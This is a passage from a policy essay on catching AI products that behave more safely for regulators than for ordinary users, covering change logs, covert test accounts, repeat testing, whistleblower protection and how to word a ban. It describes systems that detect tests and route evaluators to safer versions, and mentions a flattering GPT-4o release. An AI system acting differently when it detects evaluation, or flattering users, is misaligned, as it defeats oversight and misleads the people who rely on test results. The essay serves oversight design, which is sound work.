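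Security is the strongest reason against full disclosure. An attacker who knows which accounts have weaker filters, or how suspicious a request must look to trigger one, knows better where to attack. The public needs to know that a condition exists, roughly whom it affects and whether users get a notice, but the exact thresholds can go only to the regulator. The code already takes a similar approach. It requires a full report for the AI Office and, where needed, a public summary without details that would weaken the safeguards.

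Some risk remains, since even a summary gives attackers a hint and the regulator's files become worth stealing. But a safeguard that fails as soon as people know it exists is probably weak.

### Keeping flag and experiment logs

Inspectors could use logs to find both kinds of switch, including the harmful arm of an A/B test, even if they were turned off months earlier. For each change that could affect safety, the company would record what changed and when, who approved it, which users were eligible and how many received it. Staff could still bypass the logging system or edit old entries. To make edits detectable, the company could send a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body.

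Samwald and colleagues note that the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident, which is a good reason to start before anything goes wrong.

Storage would cost almost nothing. At 2,700 changes a day and 250 workdays a year, Meta would produce about 675,000 entries a year, which would take up less than a gigabyte at 1,000 bytes each. The main expense would be paying people to describe the changes properly and to read what others have written.

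Privacy is a more serious concern, because a log of who received which safeguards could reveal who is a child or whom the company suspects of a crime. The log should not include conversations. For random experiments, the company can store the assignment rule instead of a list of users and work out later who was affected, as long as it still has the account IDs.

Targeted switches are different because the list of accounts may be the evidence. Portland, for example, needed to know whose accounts Uber had tagged. A company could keep such lists encrypted for a limited time and release them only to a regulator with a specific reason to see them.

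### Testing without notice, and testing again

Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts are the most direct remedy for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Different people should open the accounts in several regions, using home internet connections and their own payment cards, since Uber looked for cards that seemed to belong to government workers. A regulator can then compare the results from these accounts with those from its official one.

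Twenty subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $4,800 a year, much less than the staff to run them would cost. If a harmful behaviour were switched on for a random 2% of users, 20 accounts would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them. At 0.01% of users the chance would be 0.2%, so this method would probably miss a behaviour that rare. It also can't test tiers that require customers to identify themselves.

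An account that asks only dangerous questions will soon look unusual, and the company may block it for good reasons. Testers would have to mix in ordinary requests, which would take time. They would also need legal protection, because many services forbid the requests a safety test requires. The code's ban on retaliation was written for evaluators who receive access from the company, so it may not protect someone who tests in secret.

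Repeat tests after release catch lasting changes, but they catch a temporary change only if one is run while the change is in place. The flattering version of GPT-4o was fully available for about four days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. A test on one random day every six months would have had about a 2% chance of falling in that period. A monthly test would have had a 13% chance and a weekly one 57%, and each would have detected the problem only if it measured flattery. Daily automated tests are affordable for a few narrow questions, but a regulator cannot repeat a thorough expert evaluation every day.

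Chou and colleagues recommend keeping an archive of dated versions. This would reduce the need for constant testing, but the company would have to keep enough old software running to use the archive.

### Protecting staff who report

Engineers can see things that no outside test will show, such as why a flag exists or whose accounts are on a list. A report from an engineer can expose either kind of switch, and it can provide evidence of intent, which outputs almost never do. Such a report won't help if nobody inside has noticed the problem, or if each team knows only its own part.

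Under the code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains feature flags may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect someone who reports a breach of the law. A rule meant to expose hidden switches should cover the people who operate them, including contractors.

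Such protection costs little compared with the other measures. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so a regulator needs staff who can check them. Logs would make this much easier.

### How to word a ban

A ban on any behaviour that varies with the user or place would do more harm than good, because it would forbid extra safeguards for minors and limits that local law requires. Help Net Security reported in August that the AI Omnibus would ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit images from 2 December 2026. A company that operates worldwide may need its system to behave differently by region to obey such a law, even if it would do better to block the images everywhere.

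A careless ban on test-dependent behaviour would also have outlawed AISI's July test, which literally fit that description because Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute configurations that the public couldn't get. But the institute had asked for those configurations, and they were less restricted than the public versions.

A workable rule could therefore forbid a company from making its product behave more safely for an evaluator than for ordinary users in the same circumstances, unless the evaluator knows and agrees. This would cover secretly routing a regulator's account to a safer version of the product. It would still allow safeguards for minors, regional limits and agreed tests with the filters off. Like Ferrara's definition, it would not cover a harmful experiment on a few randomly chosen users, which the duties to declare conditions and keep logs are better suited to address.

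The rule would also have to specify whether intent matters. The energy rules depend on the purpose of the design, which protects a company whose product differs by accident, but purpose is hard to prove. A rule based only on effects would catch more cases, but it would also punish a company whose faulty server happened to serve customers and not the regulator. One compromise is to require a company to open its records if it can't explain a difference, and to fine it only if it acted knowingly or negligently. The AI Act already requires intention or negligence for fines on developers of general-purpose models.
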